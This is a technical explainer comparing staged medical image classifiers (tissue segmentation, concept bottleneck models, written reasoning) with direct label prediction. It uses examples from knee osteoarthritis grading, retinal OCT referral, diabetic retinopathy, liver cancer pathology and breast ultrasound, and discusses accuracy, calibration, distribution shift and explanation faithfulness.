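# Whether intermediate reasoning stages make medical classifiers more reliable than direct label prediction

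## How staged and direct medical classifiers work, and what counts as reliable

A medical classifier is a program that assigns a scan, record or test result to a category, such as a disease or a severity grade. Most current ones are neural networks trained on thousands of cases that clinicians have labelled. In direct label prediction, the network goes from the input to the category with no readable step in between. A staged classifier first produces something a person can read, such as an outline of the tissue or a list of findings, and then predicts the category.

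An intermediate reasoning stage is appealing because clinicians work through findings themselves, and because it gives a doctor who disagrees with the label some reasoning to dispute. But the stage can also introduce errors. Whether it makes the label more reliable depends on how the stage connects to the label and on what "reliable" means.

### One knee, graded four ways

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. *Clinically integrated multi-modal transformer framework with cross-modal gated fusion and clinical nomogram* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions. Grade 0 means no sign of disease, and grade 1 means doubtful narrowing of the gap between the bones. Grade 2 means definite osteophytes (bony spurs) and possible narrowing. Grade 3 adds definite narrowing and mild sclerosis, a hardening of the bone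 beneath the joint surface, and in grade 4 all of these are severe. The step from grade 2 to grade 3 can affect treatment, because several US insurers approve a knee replacement only at grade 3 or 4, according to *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, a 2025 news report from the Radiological Society of North America.

KL-FuseNet grades knee osteoarthritis directly from the whole X-ray and its left and right halves. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning*, trained it on images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running US study, and its grade matched the reference grade on 70.3% of held-out images. They also made heat maps of the regions that most influenced each output. The software computes these maps after the grade, so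 they are not an intermediate stage.

A staged grader can begin with a tissue map. In *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026), a first network marks the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee. The software measures the gap at 16 points on each side, takes the smallest value and compares it with the gap in healthy knees. A clinician can lay the outline over the X-ray and check it by eye.

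The same system then scores osteophytes from 0 to 3 at four sites and marks sclerosis as present or absent. Named clinical findings like these, which a model scores before it predicts the label, are called concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave that name to classifiers that compute the label from predicted concept scores alone. The version of Knee-xRAI that its developers deploy follows this design less strictly. It condenses its results into 50 numbers, some of them texture statistics that few radiologists would recognise as findings, and gives the grader both the numbers and the image. That version graded 66% of test images correctly, compared with 54% for a grader that received only the numbers.

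The gap shows how much information is missing from the 50 numbers. Without a comparison with the same network given only the image, it does not show that the measurements help. KL-FuseNet's 70.3% cannot replace that comparison because, although both teams took images from the same collection of 8,260, their networks and test images differed.

The last method uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers can prompt or train the model to write out steps before giving a grade, a format known as chain of thought. *3DReasonKnee* (Sambara, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides worked examples of this kind for knee MRI, a three-dimensional scan. One example, on cartilage in part of the thigh bone, first describes how healthy cartilage looks on the scan, then names the two properties to grade, size and depth. It reports damage over more than 75% of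 the area with bone exposed, and gives grade 3 for both properties. For an X-ray, the equivalent would be a few sentences on joint space, spurs and sclerosis before the Kellgren–Lawrence grade.

Each example also has a box around the relevant region. The box is meant to support grounding, which means that a stated finding depends on the part of the image or record it refers to. The accompanying benchmark scores how much a model's box overlaps the reference box. This is a weaker test of grounding, because a model can put the box in the right place and still derive the grade from somewhere else.

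### What a stage can add

Write x for the X-ray, y for the grade and c for the intermediate output. A direct classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each grade given the image. A strict two-stage system estimates p(c|x), the probability of each set of findings given the image, followed by p(y|c), the probability of each grade given the findings. Chained together, they give

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) · p(c|x),

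where the sum runs over every possible set of findings. The formula assumes that the image has nothing further to contribute once the findings are known. "Strict" means that the label step never receives the image. The deployed Knee-xRAI is not strict, since its label step works from x and c together; Koh and colleagues call the direct connection a side channel.

A strict stage cannot add information about the grade to what the image already holds. By the data processing inequality, if the system computes the stage's output c from the image x alone, then I(x; y) ≥ I(c; y), where y is the grade and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that in two-class problems an ideal classifier working from processed input is wrong at least as often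 as one working from the raw input.

Real classifiers are not ideal, so intermediate stages could improve them, but any gain has to come from something other than new information in the image. One possible source is extra supervision. A training set with findings records which spurs a knee has and how narrow the joint is, while an ordinary one records only "grade 3". However, developers can use those annotations without building a stage. In multitask training, which Koh and colleagues describe, one network learns to output both the findings and the grade, and the grade does not depend on the stated findings. *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026) uses written descriptions of the grades as an additional training signal for a grader that predicts the grade directly from the image. So when a staged classifier trained on findings outperforms a direct one trained only on grades, the improvement may come from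 the annotations rather than the stage.

A stage can also keep misleading cues away from the label. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which knee anatomy can't reveal. The networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The cues included differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, and when the team blocked one cue, the networks learned another. *SHORTKIT-ML* describes such shortcuts as signals that predict well in the training data but are unstable under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data encountered in use. Its examples include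 chest drains serving as a proxy for a collapsed lung.

If the list of findings has no entry for the X-ray machine, the model can't use the machine as a direct input to the grade. But the network that scores the findings receives the whole image, so its scores can still reflect which machine was used. The scores can also carry information about the label beyond what the concept names describe, which is called leakage. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary set of concepts should not be expected to make a model more robust.

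Discarding irrelevant information can make a classifier more accurate. In the mathematical model that Turgeman and Tirer study, a classifier estimates the centre of each of two classes from a limited number of samples and assigns each new point to the nearer centre. Reducing the number of dimensions while preserving the separation between the classes lowers the approximate error for any finite balanced training set, because the irrelevant dimensions make the estimated centres less accurate. With unlimited data, the estimation error disappears and so does the advantage. This proves that a helpful reduction exists, but not that a radiologist's list of findings is one.

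The remaining possible benefit is extra computation, which matters mostly for written reasoning. It could help because information can be present in an image and still be hard to extract. A typical language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, and what it has written becomes input for what follows. A model that writes a paragraph before the grade therefore does far more computation than one that outputs the grade immediately, but the extra computation isn't necessarily useful.

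### What errors in the findings cost

An invented example shows how good the findings have to be. Suppose the label step is right 99% of the time when the findings are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong. If q is the accuracy of the findings, then

accuracy = 0.99q + 0.30(1 − q).

Poor findings limit the system's accuracy even when the label step is almost perfect. The system is right about 71% of the time at q = 0.60 and about 92% at q = 0.90. A direct classifier that is right 80% of the time is the better choice until q exceeds about 0.72.

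The threshold is demanding because q is the share of knees for which every finding on the list is right. If a list has ten findings, each right 95% of the time and with independent errors, all ten are right for only about 60% of knees. Breaking even would require nearly 97% accuracy on each finding. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult images, which makes fully correct lists more common than this, and some wrong findings still lead to the right label. If the label step were right 60% of the time on wrong findings instead of 30%, the break-even point would drop to about q = 0.51.

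Findings also differ in how hard they are to score. Irfan and colleagues had specialists annotate findings on subsets of only 400 to 500 images. The system's joint-space measurements agreed well with manual ones, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87 (1 is perfect). Its osteophyte grades had an average weighted kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and only 0.10 on the outer side of the thigh bone. For sclerosis, the AUC was 0.61 (0.5 is chance).

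### Four meanings of reliability

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the label matches the reference. For knees, the reference is a human reader's judgment. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues note that published values for agreement between readers range from 0.56 to 0.80, and a single reader's agreement with their own earlier grades has been as low as 0.26. Some of a classifier's apparent errors therefore reflect disagreement about the correct grade. Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between grades. The deployed Knee-xRAI identified 88% of grade 4 knees but 42% of grade 1 knees.

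Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among knees that a well-calibrated classifier grades with 90% confidence, nine in ten grades are correct. A staged system can be overconfident if its label step treats uncertain findings as certain. In the invented example with q = 0.60, such a system would report 99% confidence but be right 71% of the time. The sum in the two-stage formula avoids this error by carrying the uncertainty about the findings through to the label. Huang and colleagues report a calibration slope of 0.98, close to the ideal of 1, but this figure is for a scoring chart that combines the image score with age, weight and other clinical data, so it does not establish the calibration of the image grader alone.

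A classifier is stable under distribution shift if its performance holds at a new hospital or on a new scanner. When Alkhatatbeh and colleagues tested KL-FuseNet on X-rays from a Chinese hospital, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 66.1%, then rose to 80.0% after further training on that hospital's images. The initial drop probably understates the difficulty, because the team kept only the 2,295 of 3,162 images that two readers had independently graded the same, which excluded many of the knees that people find hard to grade. For the same reason, the 80.0% is not evidence that the retrained model is better than the original was in its original setting.

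The remaining meaning of reliability is that someone can notice an error and correct it. A strict stage has a structural advantage here. If a radiologist recognises that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can replace the predicted value with her own and have the system recompute the grade. This is called concept intervention. Her knowledge is new information, so the data processing inequality no longer limits the result. In the invented example, corrections that raise q from 0.60 to 0.90 raise accuracy from 71% to 92%. With a side channel, the correction only partly determines the grade, because the grade also depends on the uncorrected image.

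All of this assumes that readers check the tool's output. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, makes them less likely to do so. RSNA describes a study in which 11 readers graded 225 knee X-rays with and without an AI tool. Automation bias appeared in about a third of the inaccurate grades linked to an incorrect AI suggestion. The grading form came pre-filled with the tool's answers, so accepting them took the least effort.

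### Faithfulness, plausibility and medical quality

Suppose a system grades a knee image and outputs "definite narrowing on the inner side, several osteophytes, grade 3". The medical quality of this account depends on whether the knee has those findings and whether they justify the grade under the scale. Plausibility is how convincing the account looks to a reader, and faithfulness is how far it reflects what determined the output. If the system based the grade on a hospital marker in the corner of the image, the account is unfaithful, even if the findings and grade are correct and any radiologist would agree with them. An account that cited the marker as the reason for the grade would be faithful but have no medical value.

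In *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) describe a scale with 13 subdomains for rating the quality of a model's written reasoning steps. By design, the scale does not measure the model's internal computation. They also point out that a correct final answer does not prove sound reasoning. The study is still at the protocol stage, with results due in winter 2027.

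Fluent medical prose is poor evidence that a model can read the image. *Clinical applications of large language models in knee osteoarthritis* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review, gave language models average scores of around 4 out of 5 for the accuracy of their medical content. But *Comparative evaluation of GPT-4.0, Claude 4, and MedGEMMA in automatic Kellgren-Lawrence grading* (Caferri, Venerito and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 100 knee X-rays, 20 of each grade, and found that GPT-4o chose the exact grade in 26% of cases and the other two in 21%, when guessing would have scored 20%. Newer models have since replaced these, but this gap is the reason to measure the quality of a model's writing separately from its grading accuracy.

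A strict two-stage system is faithful in the limited sense that its label comes from the scores, although leakage can still make the scores mean something other than what their names suggest. A side channel removes even this limited guarantee, so developers have to test what the label depends on. Irfan and colleagues did so by setting groups of measurements to zero in the trained system. Without the joint-space measurements, the share of grade 4 knees it identified fell from 88% to 0%. Removing the osteophyte or sclerosis scores changed its agreement with the reference grades by less than 0.01. They interpreted this as matching the logic of the scale, but that is hard to reconcile with grade 2, which depends on definite osteophytes. The system's interface still shows clinicians its feature-level outputs, and someone who sees an osteophyte score next to the grade could easily assume it was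 one of the reasons for that grade.

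## Measuring tissue and lesions before naming the disease

Knee-xRAI outlines the joint space through segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image to a category such as bone, fluid or background. Some medical classifiers segment all the tissue in view, while others segment only lesions, the small areas of damage that define a disease. A second network or a fixed rule then turns the resulting map into a diagnosis or a referral.

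### From retinal scan to referral

The standard example is a system for interpreting optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light. The AI company DeepMind developed the system with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to sort new patients into four groups: urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral and observation only. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes two networks that run one after the other.

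The segmentation network gives each point of the scan one of 15 labels, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease and imaging artefacts. The team trained it on 877 scans in which ophthalmologists had outlined about three of the 128 slices by hand, roughly the work of outlining 21 full scans. Because some parts of a scan are ambiguous even to specialists, the team trained five copies of the network from different random starting points. The five maps match where the image is clear and can differ where it isn't, and a clinician can view all five.

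The classification network receives only the map, not the scan, so the system is strictly two-stage. The network was trained on 14,884 automatically segmented scans from 7,621 patients, with each scan labelled with a diagnosis and the correct referral. Five copies of the network classify each of the five maps, and the system averages the 25 results. This average is a rough version of the sum in the two-stage formula. If the maps disagree about a region in a way that affects the referral, the referral becomes less confident.

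The team tested the system on 997 other patients and used their later medical records to determine the correct referral. The system was wrong for 5.5% of them. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The best two specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system, and the other six experts did significantly worse. When the experts could also see a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight performed about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

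These results don't show whether the tissue map helped, so De Fauw and colleagues also trained a classification network of nearly the same design directly on the 14,884 raw scans. Its error rate was also 5.5%. The staged system did no better even though it had the benefit of the hand-drawn outlines and averaged 25 outputs, compared with the direct system's five. However, reducing a whole scan to 15 kinds of tissue did not measurably reduce accuracy on this decision.

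### A second scanner

All of those scans came from one type of Topcon machine. When the team ran the system on scans of 116 patients from a Heidelberg Spectralis, which produces images with higher contrast, it made the wrong referral for 46.6% of them. The segmentation network had labelled unfamiliar structures as extra layers of the retina. The five maps also differed strongly from one another, so anyone who looked at them would have seen that something was wrong.

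The team then outlined 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans and retrained the segmentation network on scans from both machines. They left the classification network unchanged and used no new referral labels. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients out of 116. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. In a smaller trial on 61 scans from a third machine, retraining with six outlined scans cut the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%, a difference of four scans.

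The map made the system easy to repair but not robust, since the unmodified version failed on nearly half of the Spectralis patients. The team tested the direct classifier only on Topcon scans, so we don't know whether it would have failed more or less often on Spectralis scans, or how many new labels it would have needed to recover.

Later work suggests that segmentation remains the weak point when the scanner changes. Researchers usually score a segmentation map by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines divided by the sum of their two areas, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. *SD-RetinaNet* (2025) reports a Dice of only 0.45 for retinal lesions when the network was trained on Spectralis scans alone and tested on other brands, and this was the best score among the methods compared. Sundberg, Zhao and Nasseri (2026), in *Automated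 2D and 3D Segmentation of AMD and DME Lesions in OCT*, point out that most OCT segmentation studies test networks only on the kind of data used to train them. Their own networks scored 0.76 to 0.82 on such data. Their outside clinical cohort had no reference lesion outlines, so they judged those maps by indirect measures such as retinal thickness.

Direct classifiers can now also be adapted to a new scanner without new diagnoses, so this is no longer a special advantage of having a tissue map. *International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes an OCT classifier that separates normal from abnormal retinal development. A conventional version failed when the hardware changed, but the developers adapted theirs to new devices, including handheld ones, without any labelled scans from those devices. Normal versus abnormal is an easier question than a four-way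 referral across more than 50 diagnoses, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Looking for lesions in diabetic eyes

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is well suited to staged classification because its grades depend on visible lesions. These include microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels, which appear as dark dots), haemorrhages, fatty deposits called hard exudates, and pale patches called cotton-wool spots. A lesion-based screening program runs a separate detector for each kind of lesion on a photograph of the retina, then combines their outputs to decide whether the patient needs a referral. A whole-image classifier predicts the referral directly from the photograph.

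By 2018, developers had reported equal accuracy for the two designs on ordinary photographs. Michael Abràmoff's group at the University of Iowa compared them on adversarial images, in which someone has slightly changed a limited number of pixels to make a classifier fail. In *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images* (2018), Shah, Lynch and colleagues altered photographs of eyes with retinopathy serious enough for referral and ran both kinds of program on them. The whole-image networks were significantly more susceptible to the alterations than the programs that detect lesions first.

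A plausible explanation is that an alteration has to mislead several specialised detectors to change the lesion-based result, but only one network to change the whole-image classifier's. But the detectors are neural networks too, and an image designed to fool one network often loses some of its effect on another, so the result depends on which program the attack targeted. All the original photographs showed disease, so the experiment measured missed cases and not false alarms. Three of the nine authors worked for IDx, a company that develops retinal screening software. The experiment also tested deliberate attacks, so it doesn't establish that lesion detectors are more reliable under ordinary distribution shift, such as a new camera or a poorly lit photograph.

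*Look at What Matters* (2026) presents a grader that learns what lesions look like from severity grades alone, without lesion outlines. Its quadratic weighted kappa averaged 0.761 over six datasets from sources it had not trained on, compared with 0.709 for a plain direct classifier. This measure penalises an error by the square of its distance from the correct grade. The plain classifier used an older base network, so the lesion step may not account for the whole gap. On one dataset with expert outlines, ordinary heat maps also located several kinds of lesion better than this grader did, which is a reason to doubt that good lesion maps produced the better grades.

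### Both designs on the same images

The largest recent gain from segmentation is in CT scans of the sacroiliac joints, which connect the spine to the pelvis. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading and diagnosis of sacroiliitis on CT images*, graded inflammation of these joints from 0 to 4. On 403 test scans from the hospital that supplied the training data, a classifier given the raw scan was right 53.3% of the time, and the same type of classifier was right 74.4% of the time when a segmentation network first found the pelvis and cropped the scan around it.

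The crop removes irrelevant anatomy, much like the helpful reductions in Turgeman and Tirer's mathematical model, but it doesn't measure anything. The classifier still grades from the pixels inside the crop, without an intermediate finding that a person could read. The 21-point gain is therefore evidence for telling a network where to look, but little evidence about whether a tissue map is a good basis for a diagnosis. The team also tested the cropped version on 130 scans from two other hospitals, where it sorted cases into three broader groups with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 89.3% at the original hospital. They did not test the raw-scan version on the outside scans.

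*Semantic Segmentation-Driven Image-Level Diagnosis of Liver Cancers* (2026) comes closer to a real test. Kopriva, Sitnik and colleagues trained a network to label each pixel of a microscope image as background or as one of three cancers: hepatocellular carcinoma (which starts in liver cells), bile-duct cancer, or a metastasis from the bowel. A fixed rule then assigns the image to the cancer that covers the most pixels. This assumes that a specimen contains only one type of tumour.

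For comparison, the team trained five classifiers that label square patches of the image and take the most common cancer among the patches as the diagnosis. These classifiers produce a coarse map, so they are not purely direct, but they never trace the tissue. In cross-validation on the 170 training images, the segmentation method correctly diagnosed 96.7% of images, and the patch classifiers 86% to 88%. The results on 102 images kept out of training were less one-sided. The table shows the number of correct diagnoses for the segmentation method and for SwinV2, one of the patch classifiers.

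| Type of image | Images | Segmentation and majority rule | SwinV2 patch classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel metastasis, standard sections | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bowel metastasis, frozen sections | 19 | 17 | 4 |
| Hepatocellular carcinoma | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Bile-duct cancer | 21 | 11 | 20 |
| All | 102 | 90 | 85 |

Frozen sections are slices that pathologists freeze and stain quickly during an operation. They look different from standard sections, and the training set had none. On them, the segmentation method kept most of its accuracy, while SwinV2 mistook 13 of the 19 metastases for bile-duct cancer. Kopriva and colleagues attribute the difference to segmentation and to pooling many pixel labels. But the segmentation method also mistook 10 of the 21 bile-duct cancers for hepatocellular carcinoma, although it had handled bile-duct cancer well in training. Without the frozen sections, it would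 have scored lower than SwinV2, 73 to 81. The bile-duct images came from only 11 patients, so either difference between the methods could shrink in a larger sample.

The general case for segmentation predates these studies. In *A Case for Reframing Automated Medical Image Classification as Segmentation*, Hooper, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that networks trained to outline a finding needed as little as a tenth of the labelled images that classifiers needed, and were up to 44.8% more robust to misleading cues, measured by AUC. These are best cases, but the mechanism is plausible. A network trained on whole-image labels can learn any cue that happens to accompany the disease, and outlines help prevent this by marking which pixels are relevant.

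*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compares large pretrained networks on chest X-rays. As classifiers, the networks found most collapsed lungs when a chest drain was visible but failed when there was none, which strongly suggests that they had learned to recognise the drain. Training a network to outline the collapsed lung itself might prevent this, but the best one in the study reached a Dice score of only 0.478. Segmentation networks can also learn shortcuts, for example from measuring marks that clinicians leave on an image.

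### What the map costs and what it omits

Drawing outlines takes expert time. Hooper and colleagues note that classification became the more common approach partly because its labels took less effort to produce, although newer methods have made segmentation networks less demanding to train. Kopriva and colleagues had four pathologists mark every training image independently, and counted a pixel as cancer if at least two agreed on the type. They dropped the images on which the four agreed least. *Managing Diabetic Retinopathy with Deep Learning* (2026), an overview, questions whether such precision is worthwhile for the retina. Ophthalmologists rely mainly on the overall grade, with a rough indication of where the lesions are, and exact outlines often add little.

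A strict system also can't recover a lesion that its first network misses, just as poor findings capped accuracy in the break-even example. The risk is greatest for small lesions. In *HierarchiRetina*, Uddin, Farhan and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks for four lesions of diabetic retinopathy. The Dice score was 0.579 for hard exudates and 0.184 for microaneurysms, which are only a few pixels wide. The microaneurysm network found about 40% of the individual lesions, and three-quarters of the spots it marked were false. Microaneurysms are the only lesion that defines mild disease, so a grader that received only these maps would have little evidence for identifying the patients whom screening is supposed to catch early.

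HierarchiRetina avoids that problem by giving its grader the photograph as well as the lesion maps. To test whether the maps affected the grade, the team blanked them out, removed them one at a time, and swapped in maps from other patients on 3,714 images. The agreement between predicted and reference grades never changed by more than 0.0003. They suspected that the training procedure had kept the connection from the maps closed, so they retrained the grader with it open, and got the same result. The lesion maps displayed beside the grade had practically no influence on it, like Knee-xRAI's osteophyte scores. Uddin and colleagues suggest that the photograph may already contain the evidence in the maps.

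The same system shows how early errors carry through to the final result. Before any lesion detection, a direct classifier decides whether an eye has retinopathy, and only the eyes it flags are graded. The system made 10,907 errors on 58,689 test images. Of these errors, 22.5% were diseased eyes that the classifier missed and 43.5% were healthy eyes that it flagged. The grader has no "healthy" option, so it could not correct the second group even when the photograph was plainly normal. A perfect grader would therefore have removed only about a third of the errors. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends tracing segmentation errors through to the final decision, because a high Dice score shows that two outlines overlap but does not establish that patients get better referrals.

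De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that their system allows only one label per point on the map, so it cannot record gradual properties such as the strength of an inflammatory reaction. They suggest that glaucoma and dementia might need a richer map, with several labels per point or extra channels for continuous measurements. The tie with the direct classifier therefore applies only to the referral decisions they tested, for which specialists had chosen the tissue labels in advance. The direct classifier would have an advantage for a disease visible only in a texture that nobody had thought to label.

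Even a complete and accurate map explains only half of the process. In the Moorfields system, a clinician can see a pocket of fluid on the map and the urgent referral that follows, but the deep three-dimensional network that turns one into the other is as opaque as a network that reads raw scans. The liver system uses a majority rule that anyone can check by counting pixels, but when its map showed the wrong cancer, the diagnosis was wrong too.

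## Accuracy of classifiers that predict named clinical findings first

If the intermediate stage is a short list of findings instead of a tissue map, the second step can be much simpler than the deep network in the Moorfields system. A small network, or even a weighted sum, can turn ten scores for bone spurs, sclerosis and narrowing into a knee grade. But ten scores may leave out too much of the X-ray, and many papers on concept bottleneck models treat lower accuracy as a normal result of making a model readable.

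### Training the two steps

A concept bottleneck model needs training images that have both a label and a value for every concept. Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where g predicts k concept scores from an image x, and f predicts the label from those scores. A developer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when a unit's value differs from its concept label. After training, the model needs only the image.

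There are several ways to fit f and g. Write L_C for the penalty on errors in the concepts, L_Y for the penalty on errors in the label, and Σ for a sum over the training cases. Independent training fits each predictor to the true values:

ĝ = argmin Σ L_C(g(x), c) and f̂ = argmin Σ L_Y(f(c), y).

The label predictor learns from correct findings but has to work with imperfect ones in use. Sequential training fits ĝ in the same way, then fits the label predictor to the predicted findings:

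f̂ = argmin Σ L_Y(f(ĝ(x)), y).

This lets f learn to discount a finding that g scores badly. Joint training fits both at once:

(f̂, ĝ) = argmin Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

λ sets how much concept errors count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a direct classifier, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential version. A small λ also lets the scores differ more from the concepts they are named after, which is one cause of leakage.

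### The knee experiment

Koh and colleagues tested these versions on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied images for KL-FuseNet and Knee-xRAI. They had 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, and each data point was one knee at one visit. They used 21,340 for training, 3,709 for tuning and 11,320 for testing, with no patient in more than one group. The ten concepts were spurs at four sites, sclerosis at four sites, and narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the joint.

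All versions used the same pretrained image network and predicted the grade as a number. The team merged grades 0 and 1, so the scale ran from 0 to 3. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical distance from the reference grade and weights large errors more heavily. The ranges are two standard deviations across repeated training runs.

| Version | Learned from finding labels | Grade computed from findings alone | Error |
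|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0.435 ± 0.024 |
| Sequential | Yes | Yes | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Joint | Yes | Yes | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Direct | No | No | 0.441 ± 0.006 |
| Direct, without the ten-unit layer | No | No | 0.443 ± 0.008 |
| Multitask | Yes | No | 0.425 ± 0.010 |

The sequential and joint models were about 5% more accurate than the direct one, so adding a readable stage did not reduce accuracy here. But the multitask network, which learned from the same finding labels and still predicted the grade directly, achieved about 70% of that improvement. The remaining difference of 0.007 is within the variation between training runs. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the finding labels, and the experiment doesn't show that the stage itself improved accuracy.

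The same question applies to the results with less data. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the direct model trained on all of it. However, each knee in the smaller set had eleven labels (ten findings and a grade), so the sequential model still used nearly three times as many labels. Koh and colleagues did not repeat this test with the multitask network. Needing fewer patients could still matter in practice because, as they point out, asking a doctor to note a few more findings on a scan may cost less than recruiting and scanning another patient.

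The finding labels also probably make the concept models look better than they are. The Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded narrowing for everyone, but its readers assessed the other findings only in people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the team set those findings to zero. Some labels for spurs and sclerosis therefore came from the grade rather than from inspection of the bone, so the findings may look more closely tied to the grade than they are. The missing assessments also forced the team to merge grades 0 and 1, because most of those knees could not be distinguished by their findings.

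The team dropped another eight findings, including cysts, because including them made the grades less accurate. These findings were absent from at least 95% of the training knees, and the networks could not learn to recognise them from so few examples. The team also could not fully recover the ten remaining findings from the internal activity of a trained direct network. The typical error was 0.68 standard deviations, compared with about 0.53 for the concept models.

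Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which a concept stage should help. Suppose an image consists of d measurements. The k concepts are a linear function of these measurements plus noise with variance σ_C², and the label is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². Excess error is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. As the training set grows, the excess error of an independently trained concept model, divided by that of a direct model, is at most

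((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 measurements and concept noise a tenth as large as the label noise, the limit is 0.10, which is a large advantage for the concept model. If the concept noise is ten times the label noise, the limit rises to 0.91 and the advantage may almost disappear. The derivation assumes that the label depends on the image only through the listed concepts. This is nearly true of the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which radiologists define by findings, but few diagnoses are defined that way.

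### Ultrasound of the appendix and the breast

In *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2023) used 1,709 ultrasound images from 579 children. They adapted the concept bottleneck to combine several views of the same child. They also designed a version for incomplete lists of findings, which learns an extra, unnamed representation to help predict the label.

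The extended model diagnosed appendicitis with an AUC of 0.80, similar to direct networks trained and tested on the same data. Again, making the model readable reduced accuracy little, but the finding annotations didn't clearly improve it either. When the model also uses the unnamed representation, matching a direct network does not show that the named findings were sufficient.

*Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024) used 8,854 images from 994 women, 249 of whom had breast cancer. A first network finds and outlines the lesion. The model then scores five properties from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging: shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern (how bright the lesion looks inside) and posterior features (changes in the image behind the lesion). Each score is a yes-or-no judgment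 of whether the property suggests cancer, and the model predicts cancer from the five scores.

The ranking depends on how much the predicted lesion outline must overlap the radiologist's for the lesion to count as found. When at least 50% overlap was required, the models using only the five findings reached AUCs of 0.863 and 0.865, a model with one additional unnamed unit reached 0.875, and a direct classifier on the same lesion detector reached 0.850. At 75% overlap, the direct classifier led with 0.876, while the others scored 0.861 to 0.871. The confidence intervals overlap widely in both comparisons, so neither approach is clearly more accurate. Both approaches used the lesion outlines, but the direct classifier did not have the five finding labels. Even a clear win for the models that predict findings would therefore not have shown whether the intermediate stage or the extra labels caused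 it.

The model predicted echo pattern, margin and shape with AUCs above 0.90, but posterior features with an AUC of only 0.616. Two radiologists also agreed less on posterior features (kappa 0.309) than on the other four findings (0.568 to 0.730). A network trained on one radiologist's opinion can't be expected to score a finding reliably when a second radiologist often disagrees. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) addresses another possible cause, that the network uses the wrong part of the image. It ties posterior features to a band of the image behind the lesion and shape-related findings to the lesion itself, and reports better predictions of both the findings and the diagnosis.

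### Findings taken from medical texts

Hand annotation is the main expense of these models. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with language models. The paper's system, KnoBo, first uses disease names to search 5.5 million PubMed articles for relevant passages. GPT-4 turns the passages into yes-or-no questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" (a hazy area in the lung). KnoBo then searches again using those questions, and repeats the process until it has 150 concepts.

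A second language model reads the reports that accompany 377,110 chest X-rays and marks whether each report implies each concept. These marks become the training labels for 150 small detectors. The skin lesion images had no reports, so GPT-4V, a vision-language model, wrote captions for 56,590 images.

The last step is a weighted sum of the detector outputs. A language model decides in advance whether each finding should count for or against each disease, and the training loss is

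L = L_CE + (1 / (N · N_C)) ‖tanh(W) − W_prior‖₁,

where L_CE is the usual penalty for wrong labels, W holds the learned weights, W_prior holds the expected signs (+1 or −1), and N and N_C are the numbers of classes and concepts. The second term penalises weights that depart from medical expectation.

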